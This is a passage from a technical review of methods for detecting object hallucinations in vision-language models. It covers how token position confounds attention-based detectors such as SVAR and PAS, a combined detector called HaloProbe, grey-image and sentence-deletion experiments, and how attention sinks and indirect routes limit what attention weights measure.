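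If 80% of the hallucinated mentions had also come early, their average attention would have been 0.38. Their later positions therefore lower the average by 0.12, which hides the fact that hallucinated objects get 0.02 more attention than real ones at any given position.

This can raise a detector's AUROC. In the example, a detector that flags mentions with low attention to the image has an AUROC of 64%, because 64% of all pairs consist of an early real mention and a late hallucinated one. Within either half of the caption, it ranks every pair in the wrong order. Attention can therefore have a good AUROC on whole captions even if, at a fixed position, it is unrelated to hallucination or related in the opposite direction.

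### Comparing mentions at the same position

*HaloProbe* reports such a reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers generated captions for 5,000 COCO images, labelled the objects with CHAIR, and averaged attention to the image over all heads in layers 5 to 18, the range that SVAR uses for this model. They then averaged these averages separately for each token position.

Attention to the image fell with position for both real and hallucinated objects. At most positions, hallucinated objects received as much attention as real ones or more. Over all positions together, real objects received more, in line with the original SVAR finding. In symbols, let *A* be the attention to the image, *t* the token position and *y* the label, real or hallucinated. Then

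$$E[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\, E[A \mid y, t]$$

The last factor is the average attention at one position, and *p(t | y)* is the share of real or hallucinated mentions at that position. Either factor can make the overall averages differ. In this data, the average is higher for real objects because of *p(t | y)*, since hallucinated mentions are concentrated at later positions, where attention is low.

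Repetition also affects the comparison. The model attends to the image more when it first mentions an object, real or hallucinated, than when it mentions the object again. Captions often return to a real object, such as the main person in the scene, while most hallucinated objects appear only once. At a given position, hallucinated mentions are therefore more likely to be first mentions, which raises their average attention. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

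Ignoring position makes real objects seem to receive more attention than hallucinated ones, while ignoring repetition has the opposite effect. With both held fixed, the result is closer to equal attention than to extra attention for hallucinated objects.

This may also help explain why SVAR did better in Chen and colleagues' test, which used only first mentions, than in its original test. Repeated mentions are usually of real objects but come with little attention to the image, so a detector that flags low attention would tend to wrongly flag them as hallucinated.

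*HaloProbe* measures attention using only the 20 image patches that receive the most, whereas SVAR adds up attention to all 576. A hallucinated word could match a real one on the top 20 patches and still give the whole image less attention, especially if some of the top 20 are attention sinks. The detailed comparison also covers only one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. It shows that the overall average is unreliable evidence about that model, but it doesn't give the position-adjusted difference in SVAR.

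A detector for ordinary captions can reasonably use the overall difference in attention, because objects mentioned late in a caption are more likely to be hallucinated. Comparing mentions at the same position is better for finding out whether the model attends less to the image when it hallucinates. But equal attention at each position wouldn't rule out dilution as a cause of hallucination. If the image's share of attention fell in nearly the same way in every caption, mentions at the same position would all have similar attention, and comparing them would reveal little about how attention affects hallucination.

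### Separating position from the model's internal signals

A classifier trained on ordinary captions may learn position first, because it is easy to learn, and make poor use of everything else. *HaloProbe* tries to prevent this by training two models and combining their outputs.

The first model receives external features *x<sub>e</sub>*, which describe the caption, and internal features *x<sub>i</sub>*, which come from the vision-language model. The external features are the word's position, the object's repetition count and whether this is its first mention. For LLaVA-1.5, the internal features are 4,096 attention values and three measures of LLaVA's confidence in its prediction. Each of the 1,024 heads has four attention values, which give the average weight on the 20 most attended patches and how widely the attention spreads over them, both when LLaVA predicts the word and one step later.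 This version can't warn of a hallucination before LLaVA chooses the word, because it needs the attention values from the later step.

The researchers balance the classifier's training data. Within each group of mentions with similar external features, they repeat examples of the rarer label until half the mentions are real and half are hallucinated. Position and repetition then can't predict the label by themselves, although the classifier can still use them to interpret attention. For example, an attention share of 0.25 may be low near the start of a caption and high near the end.

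Let *f* be this classifier's estimate of the probability that the object is real. Because each group contains equal numbers of real and hallucinated examples, Bayes' rule gives

$$f = \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{real}, x_e)}{p(x_i \mid \text{real}, x_e) + p(x_i \mid \text{hallucinated}, x_e)}$$

Dividing *f* by 1 − *f* cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{real}, x_e)}{p(x_i \mid \text{hallucinated}, x_e)}$$

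This likelihood ratio measures how much more often such internal signals occur with real objects than with hallucinated ones in the same position and repetition group.

The second model estimates *g*, the probability that an object is real given only its position and repetition count. It trains on the natural data, so *g* reflects how common hallucinations actually are in each group. Bayes' rule multiplies the two sets of odds:

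$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{1-P(\text{real})} = \frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{g}{1-g}, \qquad P(\text{real}) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If the internal signals suggest a hallucination, with *f* = 0.3, the result still depends on the mention's position. Late in a caption, where 60% of comparable mentions are real, *P*(real) is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 39%. Early in a caption, where 95% are real, it is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. With a cut-off of 50%, the detector flags the late mention and accepts the early one, although the internal evidence is the same for both.

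The final score therefore still depends on position. The method keeps position from dominating the internal classifier's training, then adds it back through *g*. *f* is more useful for judging what the internal signals contribute, while *P*(real) is the better estimate for ordinary captions.

### How well the combined detector works

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the combined detector had an AUROC of 93.5% and an accuracy of 90.0%. Its AUROC was 91.8% on Shikra and 93.6% on MiniGPT-4. For LLaVA-1.5, precision was 92.5% and recall 95.8%, but both figures are for real objects as the positive class. Together with the accuracy, they imply that the detector caught only about 60% of the hallucinations and that a little over 70% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated.

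*HaloProbe* took its results for four earlier detectors from papers that used different samples, although it calls them directly comparable with its own. The results for three of the detectors came from Che and colleagues' study, which used 200 images chosen because they led the model to hallucinate. The fourth detector was a network that Jiang and colleagues trained on separate VAR values. It had an accuracy of 84.5% and an AUROC of 90.2%.

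The accuracy figures are misleading because the two samples contain different shares of hallucinations. Accepting every mention as real would be about 70% accurate in Jiang and colleagues' data and 84.6% accurate in the newer data. The older network improves on that baseline by about 14 percentage points, and HaloProbe by about 5.

The recall figures seem to refer to different classes. Jiang and colleagues report a recall of 72.3%, which must be for hallucinated objects, because their accuracy couldn't exceed about 80% if it were for real ones. *HaloProbe* compares this figure with its own recall of 95.8% for real objects. AUROC avoids both problems. HaloProbe's AUROC is about three points higher, helped by inputs that the older network lacks.

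### What each input contributes

To measure the value of each input, the researchers replaced some of the inputs with random noise:

| Inputs kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 93.5% |
| All except attention | 82.8% |
| All except confidence | 92.9% |
| All except position | 92.0% |
| All except repetition count | 92.7% |
| All except first-mention indicator | 92.6% |
| Attention and confidence only | 92.1% |
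| Position, repetition count and first-mention indicator only | 81.7% |

Attention matters most, raising the AUROC from 81.7% to 92.9% when added to the external features. The attention values are for separate heads, not the average over heads, which position in the caption distorts.

The classifier that scores 92.1% using attention and confidence isn't given position, but it can probably estimate it from the attention values. A better test balances the test data by position, so that knowing the position doesn't help. The internal classifier's AUROC then falls noticeably, from 92.3% to 87.7%, but the classifier keeps most of its ability to detect hallucinations.

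The classifier's remaining ability could come from something other than attention to visual evidence. Its inputs still include the model's confidence and the repetition count, and the attention values from the step after the prediction could help it recognise objects that the model often hallucinates.

Training on balanced data made almost no difference to AUROC. A classifier trained on the natural data had an AUROC of 92.2% on natural test data and 87.6% on balanced test data, both within 0.1 points of the classifier trained on balanced data. But its accuracy on balanced test data was lower, at 72.5% compared with 77.6%. Balancing seems to have improved the classifier's cut-off more than its ranking of mentions.

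The researchers also tested the detectors on objects whose position was misleading, taking hallucinated objects from token positions 10 to 30 and real ones from positions 110 to 130. The combined detector averaged 62.3% accuracy across the two groups, while an ordinary classifier averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. The correction helps, but the combined detector is still unreliable in such cases, partly because *g* favours the wrong answer for both groups.

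External features matter much more when the detector decides which words to remove. In one experiment, GPT-5 deleted the objects that HaloProbe flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 51.6% to 17.6%, but only to 37.4% without the external features. The detector can rank mentions well without these features, but deleting words also requires a good cut-off, and *g* supplies information about how common hallucinations are at each position. CHAIR provided both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from the detector learning CHAIR's mistakes.

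### Do real objects receive more attention?

Jiang and colleagues found more attention for real objects in layers 5 to 18, while *Same Attention, Different Truths* found no systematic difference in later layers. Position could explain why the results differ by layer. In *HaloProbe*'s plots of first mentions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image fell rapidly with position in the first ten layers and stayed fairly stable in the last ten. Hallucinated objects tend to appear later in captions, so their position should lower their average attention mainly in the earlier layers. If the difference between real and hallucinated objects comes mainly from position, it should therefore be larger in earlier layers and small in later ones, as the two studies found. The fit is only approximate, because neither group of ten layers matches the ranges in those studies.

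In the last ten layers, hallucinated objects sometimes received more attention than real ones at the same position. HALMES found a similar pattern in the deep layers of newer models.

For LLaVA-1.5, layer range, position and repetition can explain most of the conflict over average attention. The evidence for newer models is less clear. Yang and colleagues measured the image's share of attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over all words, as 9.8% in the early part of captions and 7.8% in the late part. The share was 12.6% for real objects and 10.3% for hallucinated ones, a slightly larger difference. Moving every hallucinated object from the early part to the late part would lower its attention by only about 2 percentage points, so this coarse measure of position can't explain the whole difference.

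A finer measure of position might explain the difference in average attention between real and hallucinated objects, because attention is highest near the very beginning of a caption, where real objects are common. Attention may also fall faster for object words than for other words. But Chen and colleagues found that SVAR detects Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucinations better than token position alone does, which suggests that the model's attention contains some information beyond position. Comparing attention to the whole image at first mentions of real and hallucinated objects, matched by position, would show whether real objects still receive more attention in this model.

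## Whether detectors read the image or the position of the word

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so a detector could do well using only a word's position. Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested how far word position explains the results of seven detectors. All seven work in a single run of the model and need no trained classifier. SVAR and PAS use attention. Internal Confidence searches the image tokens for the object's name, while Contextual Lens and GLSim measure how similar the word's vector is to vectors from the image. Two simpler detectors use only the model's output probabilities. One flags words that had a low probability, and the other flags words where the probabilities had high entropy.

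Six models described the same 5,000 COCO photographs in detail, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers took the labels from CHAIR and scored only the first token of each object's first mention.

### A baseline that uses only position

The baseline scores each object by the token position in the caption where its name begins, so an object at token 60 scores 60. A second version divides this position by the caption's length, so the same object scores 0.75 in an 80-token caption. This relative position is only available once the caption is finished. Neither version uses the image, the attention weights or the object's name.

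The table gives AUROC first and AUPRC second, in percent. The last column gives the AUPRC expected by chance.

| Model | SVAR | PAS | Position | Relative position | Chance (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.4 / 49.3 | 83.4 / 51.4 | 83.2 / 50.9 | 84.6 / 56.3 | 22.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.1 / 51.9 | 84.0 / 56.5 | 83.4 / 54.7 | 84.7 / 59.8 | 25.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.7 / 68.7 | 89.1 / 69.3 | 88.5 / 66.3 | 88.7 / 67.9 | 26.2 |
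| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 / 50.5 | 77.1 / 44.0 | 73.9 / 37.2 | 74.2 / 39.1 | 20.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 81.0 / 48.1 | 78.8 / 39.8 | 77.0 / 37.0 | 77.8 / 41.2 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.2 / 33.7 | 74.9 / 31.1 | 72.2 / 27.2 | 72.7 / 29.7 | 15.1 |
| Average | 81.3 / 50.4 | 81.2 / 48.7 | 79.7 / 45.5 | 80.5 / 49.0 | 21.4 |

On average, relative position comes within a point of both attention scores on AUROC. On the two LLaVA models, it beats both scores on both metrics, and even the plain token count beats SVAR. An AUROC of 84% on LLaVA-1.5, the model that detection studies use most, is well above the 50% expected from random guessing but no better than counting tokens. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with this baseline.

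The baseline stayed competitive when the researchers sampled captions at random with three different seeds, and also when Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed words that didn't refer to objects in the picture, such as "phone" in "phone number". When the prompt asked for the most obvious objects first, relative position had the best average AUROC, at 81.8%. In that test, however, every figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B matches the original to the last decimal. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is insensitive to the wording, but a copying error seems more likely.

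Length is a useful signal in other settings too. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested vision-language models on chest X-rays and found that a classifier using only response length detected hallucinated responses with an AUROC of 84.3%. Adding three other features raised this to 85.8%. But a long response has more chances to contain an error, so part of that result doesn't carry over to judging single words. For text-only question answering, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length averaged 67.1% for a Llama model, close to a more elaborate detector called eRank (67.8%) but well below perplexity (78.4%), which uses the model's own word probabilities.

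Chen and colleagues also compared the detectors' scores for individual objects with token position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the rank correlation was at least 0.70 for SVAR, PAS, Contextual Lens and GLSim, and at most 0.43 for Internal Confidence and the two probability-based detectors. In sample captions that named the same object several times, SVAR tended to score later mentions as more likely to be hallucinated.

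A correlation doesn't show that SVAR responds to position itself. Objects that come late in a caption may also be smaller and harder to see, in which case even a detector that measured visual evidence perfectly would give them worse scores.

### Removing or replacing the earlier sentences

To separate these possibilities, Chen and colleagues changed the text before an object and left the image alone:

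1. Take an object from the fifth sentence of the caption or later, and record the detector's score for it.
2. Delete all the complete sentences before it, run the model on the shortened caption, and record the new score.
3. Return to the original caption, replace each earlier sentence with a neutral one of similar length, and record the score again.
4. Compare the average change after deletion with the average change after replacement.

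The neutral sentences came from a pool of eight that Gemini wrote, each 11 to 47 tokens long. One is "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced."

Deletion changes both the object's position and the content of the text before it. Replacement changes the content and leaves the position almost the same. The part of the drop that deletion causes and replacement doesn't is therefore attributed to position:

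$$\text{share due to position} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{delete}} - \Delta_{\text{replace}}}{\Delta_{\text{delete}}}$$

If deletion lowered a detector's average score by 1 standard deviation and replacement lowered it by 0.07, the share would be 93%.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the share was about 98% for PAS, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence didn't change, because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption. The probability-based detectors instead rated objects as more suspicious after deletion. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a word is less predictable without the sentences before it.

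SVAR and PAS depended on position in all six models, but less in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4 than in the older models. The figures of 93% and 98% therefore shouldn't be applied to every model.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues hypothesize that the model infers hallucinated objects from its earlier text. If PAS measured this inference, it should change when a remark about composition replaces a sentence about a plate and a knife, but in the replacement test it hardly changes. PAS mostly reflects the amount of text and depends little on its content, as one would expect from a score that uses only layer 0. The image-swapping experiments still support the hypothesis itself.

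### What the percentages measure

The 93% is a share of the change in SVAR's score, not of SVAR's ability to detect hallucinations, and the two can be very different. For example, a detector could add 0.01 for every token before the object and another 0.5 if the object is missing from the picture. Deleting 60 tokens would lower every score by 0.6, while replacing them would change nothing, so by this test, position accounts for 100% of the drop. Yet at any fixed position, this detector separates real from hallucinated objects perfectly. The intervention shows that moving a word changes its score, but the score can also depend on the image.

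The experiment doesn't separate two effects of position. Deleting sentences leaves fewer tokens to share the model's attention, and it moves the object word closer to the image tokens. The experiment also doesn't show that position is merely a shortcut. If a long caption weakens the model's attention to the image and this causes hallucinations, then a score that tracks caption length is tracking part of the cause.

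The replacement sentences aren't entirely neutral either. Several mention lighting, textures or the background, and a caption can repeat the same sentence because the method picks whichever is closest in length. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They preferred readable sentences to blank filler so that the caption would still resemble natural language.

### Replacing the photograph with a grey image

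In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the role of the image directly by replacing each photograph with a plain grey image and recalculating the scores. They kept the captions and labels the same. A detector that depends on the image should do no better than chance on this test, because the image no longer contains any objects.

With the grey image, SVAR and PAS kept almost all of their AUPRC on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Internal Confidence and the probability-based detectors fell to chance or below, and Contextual Lens and GLSim ended just above it. SVAR and PAS also kept their performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. Results were mixed on newer models, where SVAR did worse on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and PAS did worse on InternVL2.

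This is stronger evidence than the deletion test because it measures detection, not just a change in score. A grey image still takes up 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, and the share of attention they receive can still fall as the caption grows. That seems to be enough for SVAR to work about as well as before. The caption still carries some information about the original photograph, since the model wrote it with that photograph in its input. But the probability-based detectors had the same caption and fell to chance, so this information alone doesn't make detection easy.

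Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations into two groups. They gave the model this image with the original caption up to each hallucinated object and checked which word it predicted next. If it still predicted the same object, they classed the hallucination as language-based, because the text was enough to produce it. They classed the rest as image-sensitive, which should include cases where the model misread something in the picture, such as an ambiguous shape.

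For language-based hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five detectors that use internal signals beat the two probability-based ones by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. For image-sensitive hallucinations, the probability-based detectors matched the best of those five and beat some of the others by up to 11 points. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, they beat all five.

Detectors that look for low probabilities likely miss language-based hallucinations because these fit the text so well that the model gives them a high probability. Such hallucinations may also come later in captions, when there is more text to suggest an object, which would help any detector that responds to position. Token position alone could beat the probability-based detectors on these hallucinations.

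The image-sensitive group is harder to interpret. A plain grey image is unlike the pictures the model normally describes, so it could change a prediction just because it is unusual. Some language-based hallucinations may therefore have been wrongly counted as image-sensitive.

### Asking for small objects first

Chen and colleagues suggest that a word's position works as a signal because models usually describe large, prominent objects first. Small objects come later, and models are more likely to get them wrong. Different instructions could change that order. A blind user, for example, might want to hear about the things that are easiest to miss.

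The researchers therefore asked the models to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see elements first and then the prominent ones. They mainly compared objects that appeared in both the original and new captions of the same image. These objects have the same label and visual evidence in both captions, so a detector that measured the evidence should do about equally well on both.

LLaVA-1.5-13B now hallucinated much earlier in its captions. SVAR and PAS fell close to chance on AUPRC and dropped behind Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. Token position did no better than the probability-based detectors. SVAR and PAS also got much worse on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but declined less on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

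The comparison covers only objects that the model invents under two different prompts, and these hallucinations are probably unusually persistent. Even so, a detector isn't a dependable safeguard if users can disable it by asking for a different order. A developer who tested SVAR only on ordinary descriptions would not discover this problem.

### Where attention does better than position

The case against SVAR is much weaker for newer models. Chen and colleagues repeated their tests on Objects365, another collection of annotated photographs, and on COCO with two more recent models. The table shows SVAR's lead over relative position in AUROC points:

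| Model | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +5.1 | +14.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | +3.2 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +3.5 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.4 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +0.2 | – |

On COCO, SVAR leads by 3 to 5 points on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. The lead is larger on AUPRC, at 11 points for Qwen3-VL, 7 for InternVL2 and 4 for Gemma 4.

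The result for Qwen3-VL on Objects365 is the clearest evidence that SVAR can contain information beyond position. The model's hallucinations come late less consistently there, and relative position reaches only 57.0%, while SVAR reaches 71.5%. SVAR's performance on this model also drops when a grey image replaces the photograph, so at least some of the extra information probably comes from the picture.

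SVAR also beats position on InternVL2, but this case is more doubtful because Chen and colleagues don't list the combination among those that lost performance with the grey image. SVAR's advantage may come from the text, or from the object's name if the model both hallucinates some objects more easily and attends less to the image when naming them.

In the successors to two of these models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, SVAR's lead shrinks to less than half a point on AUROC, though it is still 6 and 2 points respectively on AUPRC. With the grey image, SVAR also lost less of its performance on Qwen3.5 than on Qwen3-VL. Attention therefore isn't necessarily a better guide to what is in the picture in a newer model.

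A word's position can't help a detector on yes/no questions. SVAR did well above chance on them in Wen and colleagues' test but below chance in Nguyen and colleagues', so these results don't settle whether detectors rely on the image or on the word's position.

### Combining detectors

If SVAR and PAS contain information that position lacks, adding them to position should improve detection. Chen and colleagues tested this by training logistic regressions on the detectors' scores for 5,000 COCO training images and evaluating them on the usual 5,000. They began with position alone and added the other detectors in groups. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

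| Scores in the combination | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| Position, SVAR, PAS | 53% |
| The same, with Contextual Lens and GLSim | 61% |
| The same, with Internal Confidence | 66% |
| The same, with the two probability-based detectors | 71% |

SVAR and PAS add almost nothing on this model. Dividing the position by the caption's length helps more, since relative position alone scored 56% in the main comparison. The full combination also raises AUROC from 83% to 89%.

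The probability-based detectors are among the weakest on their own but still add five points when added to a combination of all the others. This fits their better performance on image-sensitive hallucinations, which the other detectors are more likely to miss.

Adding SVAR and PAS to position improved AUPRC substantially on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, but contributed almost nothing on LLaVA-1.5-13B. This comparison measures what attention adds once position is known, which the deletion test does not establish.

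The full combination did best on all six models, but how much each group adds varies by model. Contextual Lens and GLSim help on most of the models but not noticeably on Qwen3-VL, and the probability-based detectors help most on the two LLaVA models. A combined detector needs labelled captions for training, while SVAR and PAS need them only for choosing layers.

### Trained per-head classifiers

Chen and colleagues left out detectors that use a classifier trained on the model's signals, so their percentages don't apply to DHCP, HALMES or Jiang and colleagues' network. A classifier with a separate input for each attention head could use some heads to estimate the word's position and others to detect whether attention is unusually low for that position.

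Jiang and colleagues' network scored 90% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 16 points above SVAR on the same mentions. In the Princeton test, the baseline that uses position alone scored 83% to 85% on this model. This suggests that much of the 16-point gain could come from a better estimate of position, but the comparison is rough because the two studies selected mentions differently.

Some evidence suggests that trained classifiers use more than the word's position. The internal classifier in *HaloProbe* kept an AUROC of about 88% on test data balanced by position, and the complete detector performed consistently at different points in the caption.

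*MetaToken* seems to offer further support. It ranked its features with LASSO, a regression method that drops inputs adding little to the prediction. In the ranking averaged over four models, the number of times the caption mentions the object came first, attention to the image second, and relative position last of eleven. The researchers conclude that position adds only minor information, even though it looks like a good feature on its own.

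But position's low rank only means that it adds little to the other features, some of which already contain information about position. The third-ranked feature is the sum of the log probabilities of all tokens from the start of the caption up to the object. Each new token makes this sum more negative or leaves it unchanged, so the sum roughly tracks the number of tokens. The attention values can also carry information about position. Attention had an advantage in the ranking too, because it was ranked as a single feature by the largest of its 32 coefficients.

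The grey-image test would be a more direct check. If a trained classifier kept its AUROC after a grey image replaced the photograph, its accuracy on ordinary captions wouldn't be evidence that it uses what the picture shows.

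## What an attention weight measures and what it leaves out

VAR, SVAR and PAS all add up attention weights, but a weight only partly determines how much information a head takes from a token. A detector's score can therefore depend on the photograph without measuring how much the photograph contributed to a word.

### Weight times value

A head turns each token's vector *x<sub>j</sub>* into a value and then converts that value to the format of the model's running state, the vector that every layer adds to. If *f* stands for both steps together, the head's output is

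$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

where *W<sup>V</sup>*, *b<sup>V</sup>* and *W<sup>O</sup>* are learned in training. Token *j* therefore contributes a vector of length *a<sub>j</sub>* × ‖*f(x<sub>j</sub>)*‖, and the attention weight is only the first factor.

Suppose a head gives 0.60 of its attention to a background patch whose transformed value has length 0.1, and 0.10 to a patch of a dog whose transformed value has length 2. The background patch adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output. The dog patch adds one of length 0.20, over three times as long, with a sixth of the attention. For another word, the same head might give the background patch 0.40 and the dog patch 0.30. VAR is 0.70 for both words, but the dog patch's contribution has tripled to 0.60.

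In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each token's contribution instead of its weight, which they call norm-based analysis. They applied it to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of *f(x)*, the vector that the attention weight multiplies, typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

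The two measures differed most for the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each paragraph. The separator received a lot of attention but contributed little, because heads that gave it high weights also gave it short value vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. These results support an earlier hypothesis that heads attend to the separator when no other token is useful, since a head's weights must add up to 1 and can't all be zero.

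The length of a contribution leaves out its direction. Two contributions of equal length can point in opposite directions and cancel out. A long contribution can also make a word less likely. If a model is about to write "bench" and a head attends to an empty patch of grass, the patch may count as evidence against a bench. Attention weights and contribution lengths are never negative, so neither can show whether the patch made the word more or less likely.

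Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often the most attended part of the input lowers a model's confidence in its answer. They removed that part and checked whether confidence fell. On questions about images, it rose in about 40% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the direction of the effect were random. Multiplying the attention weights by the length of the values didn't fix this. Multiplying them by their gradients, which indicate whether more attention would raise or lower the answer's score, reduced the figure to 6%. The models were older than LLaVA and chose from a fixed list of answers, but attention weights are never negative in newer models either, so their sign still can't show whether a region supports or opposes the answer.

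The effect of a head's output also depends on the vector it is added to, which already contains information from earlier layers. A contribution of length 0.20 matters less if that vector has length 20 than if it has length 1. Kobayashi and colleagues included this existing information in their analysis in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* and found that attention mixes information between tokens less than earlier work had assumed.

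### Image tokens that attract attention but add little

In vision-language models, some image tokens act like BERT's separator token. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives high attention to certain image tokens whatever word it is processing, and calls them visual attention sinks. In one picture, the same irrelevant patches received high attention for both "knife" and "cup."

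They identify a sink from its vector, without using the attention weights. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, two of the vector's 4,096 numbers, at positions 1415 and 2533, become extremely large in sinks. The start token, a well-known sink in language models, has large values at the same two positions. The test compares the larger of the two with the typical size of all the numbers:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{i=1}^{4096} x_i^2}}$$

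A token counts as a sink if *φ* is at least 20. The large values appear in layer 2 and persist to the last layer, so these sinks can affect SVAR but not a score from layer 0.

When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the sinks, the model performed almost as well as before, but blocking the same number of random image tokens caused performance to drop significantly. The sinks also added much less to the running state than other image tokens did, as measured by contribution length, the measure Kobayashi and colleagues used.

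Kang and colleagues describe the sinks as mostly in the background, but so are most image tokens. On COCO, 93.7% of sinks were in the background, compared with 90.5% of all image tokens. On Pascal VOC, the figures were 90.5% and 82.9%. A detector therefore couldn't remove sinks reliably just by ignoring the background.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the values directly in *VisiPruner* and found that highly attended sinks had much smaller values than other image tokens. When they removed the visual sinks from one example, nearly all of the 5.3% of attention those sinks had received moved to sinks in the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input. VAR would have fallen by about five percentage points, although the model had lost almost no visual information.

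That is more than the gap SVAR relies on in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is about three percentage points between real and hallucinated objects. A difference in attention to sinks could create or hide a gap of this size. For example, if there is no bench for a head to attend to and its attention goes to a sink instead, VAR falls if the sink is the start token but may not change if the sink is an image token.

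Kang and colleagues suggest a simple correction, the visual non-sink ratio, or the share of a head's image attention that goes to tokens other than sinks. In the example with the dog, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.70, or 14%, for the first word and 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%, for the second. Multiplying VAR by this ratio gives the attention to non-sink image tokens. Kang and colleagues used the ratio to choose heads, then moved attention in those heads from sinks to other image tokens. This lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucination only slightly, from 45.0% to 43.2%.

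### Where the sinks come from

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), Fan, Tong and colleagues traced sinks back to the vectors that enter the language model and found two kinds. The image encoder produces tokens with unusually long vectors, but the language model makes little use of them. The language model's own sinks are different tokens, whose vectors are already nearly the same across images when they enter the model (their cosine similarity is above 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). After the second layer's feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, these vectors point in almost the same direction as the start token's vector.

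It is doubtful that attention to a sink should count as attention to the picture, because the sink's vector hardly depends on what the picture shows. Some researchers think the encoder's sinks store information about the image as a whole. Fan and colleagues disagree, because these vectors are even more alike across images, with a similarity above 0.99. Removing both kinds of sink left LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on a range of tests almost unchanged, at 52.8 compared with 52.7.

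The same study also describes "dead" tokens, which carry no image-specific meaning and attract little attention. Dead and sink tokens together make up about 40% of image tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, that would leave roughly 350 of the 576 tokens with information about the particular picture.

### Reaching a word through the text

Attention weights on the image tokens also miss visual information that earlier layers have already copied to other tokens. LLaVA's prompt tokens can attend to the image in one layer, and the position that predicts the next word can attend to those prompt tokens in a later layer. Caption tokens can pass on visual information in the same way.

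Suppose a head gives 0.10 of its attention to the image and 0.60 to prompt tokens that gave 0.40 of their attention to the image in an earlier layer. Multiplying the weights gives a rough indirect share of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, more than twice the direct share. This calculation ignores the value vectors and everything else the prompt tokens contain, but it shows how VAR can be low for a word that depends heavily on the image.

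Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested which route models use. They asked the same question about two images with different answers, such as a circle and a square. While the model processed the first image, they replaced the vectors of one group of tokens with those from the second. If *y′* is the correct answer for the second image, the effect is

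$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(y') - P_{\text{first}}(y')}{P_{\text{second}}(y') - P_{\text{first}}(y')}$$

If the probability of "square" is 2% with the first image, 92% with the second and 74% after the replacement, restoration is (74 − 2) / (92 − 2), or 80%. In that case, the replaced tokens carry most of the information that decides the answer.

The researchers also replaced the question's tokens in every layer at once, so that the text carried information from one image and the image tokens came from the other. The table gives the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that followed the text:

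| Task | Simple shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 90% |

The model took an object's name directly from the image tokens but took spatial relations from the text. When the prompt listed the possible answers, visual information in the text influenced the object's name much more.

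A model can also switch routes when one is blocked. Salazar and colleagues blocked all attention from the last position to the image, which would make VAR zero in every head. Accuracy barely changed, even on naming objects, where the model normally uses the direct route. On simple shapes, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. When they instead stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Blocking a route therefore shows whether a model can answer without it, but replacing vectors gives better evidence of which route the model normally uses.

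These results are fairly encouraging for detectors that look for object names, since naming an object was the task that used the direct route. But the experiment covered short answers, and its vector replacements used only pairs that the model had answered correctly. The experiment doesn't show which route a model uses in the middle of a long caption or when it hallucinates.

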